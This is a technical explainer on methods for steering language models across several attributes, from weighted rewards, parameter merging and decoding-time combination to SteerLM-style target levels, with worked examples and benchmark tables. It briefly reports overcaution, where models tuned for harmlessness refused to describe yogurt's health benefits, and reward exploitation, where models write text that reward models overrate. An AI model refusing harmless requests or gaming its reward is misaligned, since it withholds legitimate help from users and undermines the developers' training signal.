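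Users could express a trade-off through the mix of examples they provide. Hong and colleagues mixed pairs in which the better answer responds to a harmless request with pairs in which it refuses a dangerous one. As the share of harmless-request pairs rose, ICRM got better at recognising when to respond and worse at recognising when to refuse. In another test, they reversed the preference in a fraction of the examples and measured the fraction of the model's choices on new pairs that followed the reversed preference. With 64 examples, the two fractions differed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

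That kind of accuracy makes the mix of examples quite different from a weight. A person who puts a weight of 0.6 on accuracy wants the answer with the higher weighted total every time, which for the two heat pump answers is B. If 60% of the examples favour accuracy and 40% favour brevity, a model that matches the mix would instead favour accuracy on about 60% of new pairs. To show how much accuracy the person would trade for brevity, the examples would need to include close calls, such as a pair in which one answer is slightly less accurate but much shorter.

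A general language model can also judge responses by written criteria. These can express rules that a weighted sum cannot, such as "reject anything with a factual error", but they rarely specify exactly how much of one attribute to trade for another. In the same experiments, a judge with 4 billion parameters scored 70.3% on RM-Bench, about as well as ICRM with 64 examples, though it tracked the share of reversed examples less closely. It used the benchmark's standard instructions, so the score doesn't show how well it would follow a user's own criteria. Hong and colleagues add that strong results from such judges often depend on proprietary models, which are expensive to run.

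### Picking from several answers

The simplest way to apply a user's weights to a language model's output is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores each one on every attribute, and the system returns the answer with the highest weighted total. The language model needs no extra training. If the user later changes the weights, the system can reuse the stored scores and switch answers almost instantly. However, writing n answers takes n times as much computation as writing one, and scoring them takes more.

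Wang and colleagues averaged ranks when preparing conversations for *HelpSteer2*. For each missing assistant message, they sampled 16 candidates and ranked them separately by fit with the rest of the conversation, by fit with the user's next message, and by general helpfulness and safety. They chose the candidate with the best average rank. Averaging ranks avoids combining scores that have different units but, like Borda count, ignores how much better one candidate is than another.

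Best-of-n can only return an answer that the model has written. Suppose all ten answers about the heat pump are between 400 and 500 words long. Their brevity scores on the original scale lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so no weight can select an answer close to B's 0.8. This is a realistic concern, since *HelpSteer2* reports that the ten answers sampled per prompt to train a language model were mostly similar, with minor differences.

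Drawing more samples improves the best answer only slowly. If one answer in 100 is as short as the user wants, ten samples will include such an answer about 10% of the time, and 100 samples about 63% of the time. If the totals follow a bell curve, going from 10 answers to 100 raises the expected highest total from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

Picking the highest total also favours answers that the reward model has overrated. If scoring errors and real differences contribute equally to the variation in totals, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the top-scoring answer's apparent advantage is error.

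### Guiding the model as it writes

A newer method applies the user's preferences to every word, so it can produce answers that the model would rarely write unprompted. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) starts with a language model trained on outputs labelled with their attributes. The model can write with or without a description of the attributes its output should have. The user then supplies a reward function, a formula that scores any combination of attributes.

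The system draws a sample of attribute descriptions from real data and computes the reward for each. It rescales these rewards to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. As the model writes, the system adjusts the score of each candidate token (a word or part of a word):

adjusted score = log p(token) + γ × average of { r(y) × [log p(token | y) − log p(token)] }

Here y is one of the sampled descriptions, r(y) is its rescaled reward, and γ sets the strength of the guidance. The term in square brackets measures how much more likely the token becomes when the model writes to match description y. Suppose the sample contains only the attributes of the two heat pump answers, and the user's weight on accuracy is 0.6. B gets a reward of +1 and A gets −1, so the system raises the probability of words typical of short answers and lowers it for words typical of long ones.

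The user can change the reward function without retraining, and the function need not be a weighted sum. It can include a minimum level for an attribute or an ideal value in the middle of its range, so it could favour the compromise answer D, which no weighted sum selects.

Peysakhovich and Berman tested the method on molecules, using a small language model that writes chemical formulas as text. They labelled each molecule with 25 properties and tried 24 reward functions, such as keeping the molecular weight near a target while limiting another property. They compared the method with reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for every reward function, and with asking the model for the ideal combination of properties. In the table, 0 is the average reward without guidance and 1 is the reward for that ideal combination.

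| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2 sampled descriptions | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance, 8 sampled descriptions | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 sampled descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Asking for the ideal combination | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With 64 descriptions, guidance nearly matched the longer training run on the median reward function. The training run had a much higher mean, partly because, for a few functions, it found molecules unlike any in the data. Peysakhovich and Berman are unsure whether to count that as success or as exploiting the formula.

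Asking directly for the ideal combination did best overall, but it requires knowing that combination in advance. It also did worse on four functions, which called for a high value of one property and a low value of another that usually rises with it. The model had seen few such molecules. On one of these functions, asking directly scored −0.14, while guidance scored 0.59.

Guidance with 64 sampled descriptions takes roughly as much computation as writing 64 separate molecules, because the model must run once per description for every token it writes. The best-of-n baseline in the experiment drew only four molecules, so it is unclear whether guidance is a better use of the same computation.

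It is also unclear how well the method would work for an assistant's answers. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules because they found that attributes in standard language datasets seldom conflict. However, helpfulness and concision conflicted in most pairs in the *HelpSteer* ratings that Tsoi and Dönmez analysed, so those two attributes would be a natural first test.

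## Language models that take a weight vector

Best-of-n and guidance apply the user's weights as the model answers, so every answer takes more computation. Developers can instead do most of the computation in advance by training language models to write differently under different weights. Some researchers train a single model that takes the weight vector as input. Others train a separate model for each attribute, then combine them by averaging their parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or by merging their predictions as they generate text.

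All of these methods aim at the same target. For a given weight vector, the ideal policy π maximises

average of [w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer that π writes, and r₁, r₂ and so on are its attribute scores. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π writes. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Without a penalty, the model could start writing strange text that the reward models overrate.

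This problem has an exact solution. Write R for the weighted sum of rewards and Z for the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and define

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_w). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π_w. Halpern and colleagues use the same solution, except that their β multiplies the reward, while β here divides it.

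Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model writes the two heat pump answers equally often. At a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, B's total is 0.08 higher than A's, so the trained model's odds of writing B over A are exp(0.08/0.1), or about 2.2 to 1. The user gets B, the short answer, 69% of the time. Best-of-n would return B whenever both answers were among the candidates. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the odds to about 3,000 to 1, which is close to best-of-n, but also lets the trained model move much further from the reference model.

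Even when training works perfectly, the answer depends on the reference model as well as the position of the slider. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as B, A is still four times as likely as B after training at w = 0.6. The user would have to lower the weight on accuracy to 0.4 to make the two equally likely.

The direct approach is to run reinforcement learning once for every weight vector. Lee and colleagues did this for 11 settings of a two-attribute slider, which took 102 GPU hours, or about nine per setting. Each run also produces a separate model to store. This is practical for an experiment with a small model but not for a product whose users can choose any setting.

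### One model trained on many weights

To train one model for every setting, the system draws a random weight vector at each step and gives it to the model with a prompt. The model writes an answer, and the system rewards it with the sum of the answer's attribute scores, weighted by that vector. The model should learn to write short answers when brevity has a high weight and careful ones when accuracy does.

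Training can give a model little incentive to respond to the user's weights, because the model can score well while hardly using them. Suppose training draws the weight on accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model can write only A or B. If it always writes B, its average total is 0.75. Switching to A whenever the weight exceeds 5/7 raises that average only to 0.78.

The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains systems to pursue several conflicting goals. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers in that field were feeding the weights into a learned function by 2011, and in 2019 Yang, Sun and Narasimhan covered the whole range of weights with one neural network. More recently, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a population of separate policies instead, arguing that conditioning on the weights scales poorly as the number of goals grows.

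*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for conditioning language models on a weight vector. The vector can enter through the prompt or through the parameters. In the parameter version, the model has several copies of some of its parameters, and the vector determines how to blend them. Wang and colleagues found that the prompt version was particularly sensitive to which weight vectors were used in training.

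*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts the user's weights in the prompt. The weights can be negative, and their squares sum to 1. A user who wants helpful but short answers might set helpfulness to 0.8 and verbosity to −0.6. For each prompt and randomly drawn vector, the system picks an answer by best-of-n and trains the model to write that answer from the same prompt and vector. It then repeats the process with the improved model. Because the model learns to imitate best-of-n, the extra samples are needed only during training. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model let users trade helpfulness against verbosity while remaining competitive with DPO, a standard method that learns a single average preference.

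With these methods, the developer chooses which weights to train on, and Lee and colleagues found that the right choice depends on the attributes. When they drew mostly balanced weights, the model handled the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its range of answers collapsed for humour against helpfulness. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored that range. A model can also score well on average while serving some users badly. If one policy beats another by a point at 90% of weight vectors and loses by a point at the other 10%, its average is 0.8 points higher, and training to maximise the average will select it.

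Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution of weights during training. At each round, it draws eight weight vectors, has the model write an answer for each, and shifts the distribution towards the vectors with the lowest totals. It then trains the model on weights from the new distribution. This should direct training towards users the model serves badly, but a low total can also mean that no better answer exists. With only answers A and B available, a perfect model would score 0.90 at a weight of 1 on accuracy, 0.80 at a weight of 0 and 0.73 at 5/7. The method would keep shifting the distribution towards 5/7, even though the model could not improve there. Comparing each total with the best achievable one would avoid this, but the developer would first have to know the best achievable total.

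The researchers compared methods by *hypervolume*, the area of score combinations that at least one setting equals or beats, measured from a fixed low point. Measured from zero, answers A and B have a hypervolume of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO reached 10.6, compared with 7.7 for Panacea, which writes the weights into the model's parameters and draws them from a fixed distribution, and 6.6 for Rewards-in-Context, which puts target levels in the prompt. Hypervolume measures the quality of the whole range of answers but doesn't measure whether each setting produces the answer its user wanted.

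All three methods started from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and reward models scored their answers. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but a second reward model, not used in training, gave them lower scores. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with other reward models, MAESTRO kept its lead and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

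### Averaging the parameters of several models

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They make several copies of one starting model and train each copy on a single reward. When a user supplies a weight vector, the system averages the copies' parameters in those proportions. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, every parameter becomes 0.6 times its value in the accuracy model plus 0.4 times its value in the brevity model. (Machine learning researchers also call parameters "weights", which makes these papers confusing to read.)

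*Personalized Soups*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues, also merges separately trained models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the preferences in *Personalized Soups* as binary and the prompts as handwritten. Binary preferences suit a user who wants to switch an attribute on or off better than one who wants to set a precise trade-off.

The exact solution shows why averaging parameters is only an approximation. If π₁ is the ideal policy for accuracy alone and π₂ the ideal policy for brevity alone, then apart from a constant,

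log π_w = w₁ log π₁ + w₂ log π₂

The correct procedure is to average the logarithms of the models' probabilities. Averaging the models' parameters gives the same result only if those logarithms change linearly as the parameters move from one model to the other, which they generally don't.

Averaging two models' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. For example, a toy model might multiply two parameters, a and b, that both start at 1. Training raises a to 3 in one copy and b to 3 in the other, so each copy outputs 3. Averaging the parameters gives a = b = 2 and an output of 4 instead of 3. If training had raised each parameter only to 1.1, the merged model would output 1.1025, close to the correct 1.1. Merging therefore works best when the copies share a starting point and stay close to it. Training each copy strongly on its attribute makes it better at that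 attribute but can make the merged model less reliable.

*Rewarded soups* reported that merging efficiently produced Pareto-optimal models across several large tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable. Lee and colleagues found that the method reached a hypervolume of 8.8 on harmlessness and helpfulness, better than Panacea but well below MAESTRO's 10.6. The gap with MAESTRO was wider on humour and helpfulness, where the method reached 5.5 and MAESTRO 8.9.

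Bone Soups, a 2025 method by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, tries to make the average more accurate by training each copy on a mixture of rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. It then adjusts the proportions in which it merges the copies. Bone Soups scored 9.5 and 7.0 in the same two tests and tied with MAESTRO on a summarisation task, but its range of answers collapsed when Lee and colleagues used a 60–40 mixture, the setting Xie and colleagues had recommended.

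Developers can also train the parts together so that they work well when mixed. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, did this with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per attribute. At each training step, the system draws a weight vector and mixes the adapters in those proportions. The mixed model then writes several answers, and the system rewards them using the same weights. Each adapter therefore learns from answers that the mixture produced, whereas separately trained models do not.

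An experiment tested which part of the design mattered by measuring how far the average helpfulness score moved across 11 slider settings. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the other attribute was harmlessness.

| What varied in training | Range of helpfulness scores |
|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights together | 1.93 |
| Reward weights only | 0.14 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

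The slider has a real effect only when the reward weights and the mixture vary together. If only the reward weights vary, the model has no information about which weights apply to the answer it is writing, and varying only the mixture means that training pushes every mixture towards the same balance.

LambdaMix also did better than methods that put the weights in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras's version of prompt conditioning moved helpfulness by only 0.30 across the same settings, and its hypervolume was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for LambdaMix. MAESTRO succeeded with the weights in the prompt, but Karouzos and Aletras did not test it, and the two groups used different models, reward models and training methods. Their result shows that a prompt can be a weak control under ordinary training, but not that it must be. That weakness fits the small incentive in the heat pump example.

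The results also varied by model. On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix scored lower on both tasks than HoE, which trains separate adapters and a router to choose among them. On maths problems with formatting instructions, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.53, compared with 0.56 for HoE.

At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both attributes than every model trained for a single fixed weighting, including those trained for equal weights. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as a model shared across all of them. The single-weighting models had therefore probably not reached their best, even though each had as much training as LambdaMix had in total. LambdaMix's advantage over them was found with this amount of training, and longer training might change it.

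LambdaMix also rescales each attribute's scores before applying the weights, so that every attribute has the same spread among the answers to a given prompt. As with any rescaling within a batch, the same weights then trade off the original scores at a different rate for each prompt. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that their training need not optimise any fixed weighted sum of those scores. The rescaling raised hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but on only two of four for maths. For rewriting comments to hide personal details, it lowered hypervolume on both models tested.

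### Combining models as they write

Since the correct procedure is to average log-probabilities, a system can keep the single-attribute models separate and do exactly that. If the weights sum to 1, then

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

The powers of π_ref add up to one, and each reward gets the right weight. In the heat pump example, with β at 0.1, the accuracy model gives odds of exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, in favour of A, and the brevity model gives odds of exp(0.5/0.1), or 148 to 1, in favour of B. Raising these odds to the powers 0.6 and 0.4 and combining them gives odds of 2.2 to 1 in favour of B, the same as a model trained directly for those weights.

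The accuracy model writes A 88% of the time and the brevity model less than 1% of the time. Averaging these probabilities, with a 60% weight on the accuracy model, would produce A 53% of the time, even though A has the lower total. The product accounts for how much more likely each model is to write one answer than the other.

Multi-Objective Decoding, which Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the formula to one token at a time, because there are far too many possible answers to compute it for each one. At each step, the system raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of the user's weight for that model, multiplies the results across models, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

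This is again an approximation, because rescaling at each token ignores what comes later. Suppose two models each give two possible openings a probability of 50%. After the first opening, both models assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After the second, each gives a different continuation a probability of 99%. With equal weights, the exact formula gives the second opening a probability of 17%, because no continuation of it is likely under both models. Combining the models one token at a time gives it 50%, because their disagreement affects the probabilities only after the opening has been chosen.

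*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training the separate models by giving one ordinary language model a different instruction for each attribute, such as "use concise language". For each candidate token, the attribute's reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the instruction makes that token. The same formula combines the instructed versions of the model. The system also multiplies the result by the probabilities from a version given all the instructions and weights together, and amplifies the difference from the uninstructed model.

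MATO also changes the user's weights during the answer. It adds up each attribute's reward so far and replaces the original weight with

new weight ∝ original weight × exp(−reward so far / τ)

Weight shifts from attributes that are doing well to neglected ones. The constant τ, which Luo and colleagues set to 1, controls how far the weights can move. Suppose the user sets 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, and accuracy's accumulated reward is 1 higher than brevity's. The weights for the next token become 0.36 and 0.64, which reverses the user's priorities. That may help someone who wants every attribute to reach a reasonable level, but it works against someone who cares more about accuracy, because doing well on accuracy lowers its weight.

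MATO's main test doesn't show whether this is a problem, because it gave every preference equal weight. The test used 945 questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table compares MATO with listing the preferences in the prompt.

| Model | Score on worst-served preference, prompt only | MATO | Answers scoring at least 3 on all four, prompt only | MATO |
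|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.23 | 3.42 | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.96 | 3.22 | 66% | 73% |

The gains are modest and come only partly from changing the weights. On a smaller model, keeping the weights fixed lowered the worst-preference score from 1.87 to 1.80. In a separate test with six weightings of humour and helpfulness, MATO offered a better range of trade-offs than the other methods that needed no training. Methods that required training produced smoother trade-offs but generally lower reward scores.

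Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine policies during training as well. They argue that when a developer adds the rewards together first, conflicting attributes pull the same parameters in different directions, and the model learns a compromise that serves each of them poorly. Their method, PRISM, learns one policy per attribute and a single "negative" policy for answers that fail on any attribute. The system combines them as

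π ∝ π₁^α₁ × π₂^α₂ × … / π₋^γ

Dividing by the negative policy, π₋, makes bad answers less likely. The powers α₁, α₂ and so on must add up to 1 + γ so that the reference model again appears exactly once. In the experiment on control, one attribute had a power of 0.55, the other two had 0.25 each, and γ was 0.05. Each attribute scored higher when its power was 0.55 than when it was 0.25.

PRISM saves memory by using one model for all the policies, with a short learned prefix that selects the policy. This limits how far it can separate the attributes, because training for each one updates the same parameters. Using separate attribute policies instead of one shared policy raised accuracy on a test of using software tools only slightly, from 34.4% to 36.2%.

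On science questions, PRISM's overall score with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was 62.7, against 45.0 for the best method that combined rewards. Most of that gain came from putting answers in the required format. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reported lead is 8.0 points, but one average used to calculate it doesn't match the individual scores in the same row. Recalculating that average as in the other rows reduces the lead to 2.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was 0.6 points.

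PRISM also gave weak control over the trade-off in a later comparison by Karouzos and Aletras, who adapted it to their own training setup. It moved the scores less than LambdaMix did on all three tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, its range for helpfulness was no wider than that of prompt conditioning (0.30). Liang and colleagues had shown that the weights moved scores in the right direction, but had tested only three settings.

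### Costs, and adding an attribute

Karouzos and Aletras counted what each method needs to offer a two-attribute slider on Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Training runs | Answers written in training | Adapter parameters stored | Settings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Merging separately trained models | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
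| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| One model per weight vector | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Lee and colleagues report GPU hours that follow the same pattern, with 9 for MAESTRO, 19 for merging two models and 20 for Panacea. Such figures depend heavily on the setup. Rewards-in-Context took Lee and colleagues 20 hours but Luo and colleagues only 3.4.

After training, putting the weights in the prompt adds almost no computation to generating an answer. A server can also process requests from users with different settings together, because they all use the same model parameters. A merged model generates text just as quickly, but each new weight vector requires a new merge, which is awkward when many users have their own settings.

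Combining predictions is slower than running a single model. Luo and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per token for a single trained model, 0.12 for a combination of separately trained models and 0.16 for MATO. At those speeds, a 400-token answer would take 20, 48 and 64 seconds. Running MATO's instructed versions in parallel cut its time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token. PRISM also runs its policies in parallel, so it takes about as long as one model, but it needs more computation and memory for each added attribute.

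The ranking changes when a developer adds an attribute such as warmth. A weight-conditioned model normally has to be retrained with the new reward, and it has many more weight combinations to learn. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Lee and colleagues found some transfer without retraining. They instructed a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to trade humour against helpfulness, and its answers covered four to five times the range that an untrained model produced with the same instructions. However, only humour was new, since helpfulness appeared in both pairs.

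With merging, the developer adds warmth by training one more copy of the model on it and leaves the other copies unchanged. In Lee and colleagues' setup, that would take about nine GPU hours. Combining separately trained models during generation also requires training only one more model, but that model must then run for every answer. LambdaMix lacks this advantage because its adapters are trained to work together, and a new adapter would not have been part of that training. PRISM has a similar difficulty because its negative policy depends on every reward.

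MATO is the easiest method for letting users invent their own attributes because it needs only a sentence describing each one, while the other methods need a reward model for each. The model may not satisfy all the attributes a user adds, though. When Luo and colleagues raised the number of preferences per question from two to ten, scores generally fell for every method, including MATO.

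## Target levels, steering strengths and product settings

A setting such as "humour: 3 out of 4" is a target level, so it doesn't show how much the person cares about getting that amount. Someone drafting a funeral speech and someone asking for a recipe might both set humour to 1 out of 4. The first may care a great deal about keeping humour that low, while the second may put up with a few jokes for a better recipe.

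Telling these two people apart takes a weight as well as a target level. Suppose answer E scores 4 out of 4 on accuracy and 3 on humour, while answer F scores 3 on accuracy and 1 on humour. If each person deducts w points for every point by which humour misses their target of 1, then

total = accuracy − w × |humour − 1|

E scores 4 − 2w and F scores 3. For the recipe, w might be 0.2, so E wins by 3.6 to 3. For the funeral speech, w might be 1, so F wins by 3 to 2.

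Users can't ask for a little humour with an ordinary weighted sum, because a positive weight always favours more humour and a negative weight always favours less. They can ask for it with a target level, but a target level doesn't include the weight w, so when a model can't meet every level the user has requested, its training determines which ones it misses.

### Training a model on labelled answers

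*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method for training a language model to follow target levels, using answers labelled with their levels.

They first trained an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer, then writes the answer's attribute levels as text, such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". The training data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings. They kept seven attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9.

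The predictor then relabelled the Open Assistant conversations and labelled 348,600 conversations from another dataset, HH-RLHF, which had no such ratings. Some annotators are stricter than others, so replacing human ratings with those of a single predictor applies the same standard to every answer.

In the third step, they fine-tuned a language model to write each answer when given the prompt and the answer's labels. Training minimises

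−log P(answer | prompt, labels)

The model can therefore learn from bad answers as well as good ones. Training on a rude answer labelled "toxicity:9" teaches the model what that level means without making it rude by default. After training, the user supplies the labels.

Finally, the model wrote new answers to the training prompts. The requested quality was always 9, and the combinations of levels all occurred in the existing data. The predictor rated these answers, and the team fine-tuned the model on them using the predicted ratings instead of the requested ones. If the model is asked for humour 9 and writes a dull answer, that answer becomes an example of low humour.

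GPT-4 scored the resulting 43-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts. The table gives the model's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's after the team added each part of the method.

| Version | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant answers without labels | 79.7% |
| Human labels added | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the highest-quality answers added | 98.1% |
| Predicted labels used | 102.7% |
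| More conversations added | 103.7% |
| The model's own answers added | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came simply from adding labels. The test provides little evidence about control, though, because the team always requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. GPT-4 also tends to prefer long answers, and SteerLM's were 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Twelve human annotators still ranked SteerLM first among three models, with an estimated 59% chance of beating ChatGPT 3.5, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

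The tests of control were much smaller. Dong and colleagues set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9 on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and scored the answers with an automatic classifier. The average score rose with each setting, from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, but more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3. ChatGPT 3.5, which has no such setting, scored 0.066.

Humour changed abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humour 9, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any. A user who chose 6 out of 9 presumably wanted a funnier answer. The same setting worked better on a question about how to spend a day, where the model listed activities and ended with a playful reminder to brush your teeth.

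For *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues simplified the method by replacing the text-writing predictor with a model that has a regression head for each attribute, and by skipping the final step because it had added little. On MT Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.54, compared with 6.29 for the same model trained without labels. A version trained with RLHF on another dataset scored 7.21 and needed five times as much computation.

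Raising the verbosity setting in that model lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, as measured by a formula that counts syllables and words per sentence. The formula may understate the change. At low complexity, the model described gravity as the force that pulls everything together, and at high complexity it mentioned the curvature of spacetime.

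Retraining the model without one attribute's labels showed that the attributes also affect each other. Removing the helpfulness labels slightly raised the model's score on a truthfulness test, from 0.561 to 0.575. Removing the correctness labels made its answers less helpful but raised their reading level from grade 8.7 to 9.0.

SteerLM can be sensitive to how developers run it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model on dialogue and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. That version departed from the original recipe, which trains almost entirely on existing answers, so the result is stronger evidence against the variant than against SteerLM itself.

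### What SteerLM 2.0 corrected

Nothing in the original training checks whether the model's own answers have the levels it was asked for. The model learns to reproduce existing answers, and it can do that fairly well from the prompt alone while paying little attention to the labels. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues identify this as the weakness that SteerLM 2.0 is meant to fix. The new version trains the model towards an explicit distribution, which follows from Bayes' rule:

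P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and a is the set of requested levels. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary language model writes the answer, and P(a | x, y) is a reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer has the requested levels.

Suppose a user asks how a heat pump works and sets verbosity to 1 out of 4. The ordinary model writes the long answer A 90% of the time and the short answer B 10% of the time. The reward model gives A a 2% chance of deserving a 1 for verbosity and B a 70% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.018 for A and 0.07 for B, so the ideal model writes B about 80% of the time. It still writes A about 20% of the time because the ordinary model writes A so much more often than B.

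The formula resembles the exact solution for weights, with P(a | x, y) in place of exp(R/β). But under a positive weight, a higher attribute score always makes an answer more likely, while with a target level the score can be too high. If the user asks for verbosity 2, an answer that scores 0 and an answer that scores 4 both lose probability.

The reward model predicts a single rating, so the team used a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to a fixed range, to convert it into probabilities for each level. For a predicted rating of 3 out of 4, the distribution's standard deviation is about 0.35 points, which makes a true level of 1 extremely unlikely.

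Training used ten sampled answers to each of 20,000 prompts. It compared how strongly the formula and the current model each favoured an answer over the other nine. It then made the answer more likely if the model favoured it less than the formula did, and less likely if the model favoured it more. This process ran twice.

| Version | MT Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without levels | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
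| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 39.1 | 29.9 |

The gain on MT Bench is small, and there is no gain on the other two tests of helpfulness. More importantly for users, Wang and colleagues sampled answers at only one setting: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The argument that SteerLM 2.0 should give better control is sound, but this experiment couldn't measure control because the levels didn't vary.

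The meaning of a level can also change between models. For the first *HelpSteer* model, the default for verbosity and complexity was 4. Answers in the newer dataset were about three times as long, and the team found that 2 worked better. A user who saved "verbosity: 4" would need to choose again after such an update.

### A SteerLM-style model in a later comparison

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared target levels with other forms of control. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the text it should write through a separate input, which it learns to use from the start of training. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning an ordinary model could provide the same control.

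They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, on more than 350,000 conversations in which each answer was written around some concept. For one version, the prompt listed up to four attributes with levels from 0 to 10, as in SteerLM. For another, it contained a written instruction. A language model then scored new answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed a requested concept and for fluency.

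| Model and form of control | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, written instruction, no training on these conversations | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, trained with attribute levels | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, trained with written instructions | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Mancelle, signals computed from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle, signals matched to a description | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Training with attribute levels worked far better than instructing the untrained model, but clearly worse than training with written instructions. This is probably in part because the software had to represent each concept with the four attributes, from a fixed vocabulary of 844, whose descriptions matched it best, while a written instruction could name the concept directly. Mancelle did about as well as the SteerLM-style model when its signals came from the same kind of matching.

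For a settings page, this result implies that a fixed list of attributes works if it contains what the user wants to change, and that otherwise letting the user write a sentence may work better. However, Castillo and colleagues set the levels automatically and never varied them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a level of 8 would produce more of an attribute than a level of 4.

### Turning weights into target levels

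A developer can also let users set weights, then convert those weights into levels for the model. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, scored every answer in a dataset with one reward model per attribute, wrote the scores into the prompt and fine-tuned a model to produce the answer. The training resembles SteerLM's, and the main addition is a formula that turns the user's weights into scores to request.

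The simplest conversion uses each weight as a fraction of the attribute's range. A weight of 0.6 on accuracy would set the target 60% of the way from the lowest accuracy in the training data to the highest. Equal weights on accuracy and brevity would set a middling target for each, even if the model could do better on both. Yang and colleagues say this conversion typically falls short of the Pareto front.

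Their solution is to assume a shape for the front. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two levels as fractions of their ranges, and suppose that the model can achieve any combination with z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. The front is then a quarter circle, and the point on it with the highest weighted sum is

z₁ = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²), z₂ = w₂ / √(w₁² + w₂²)

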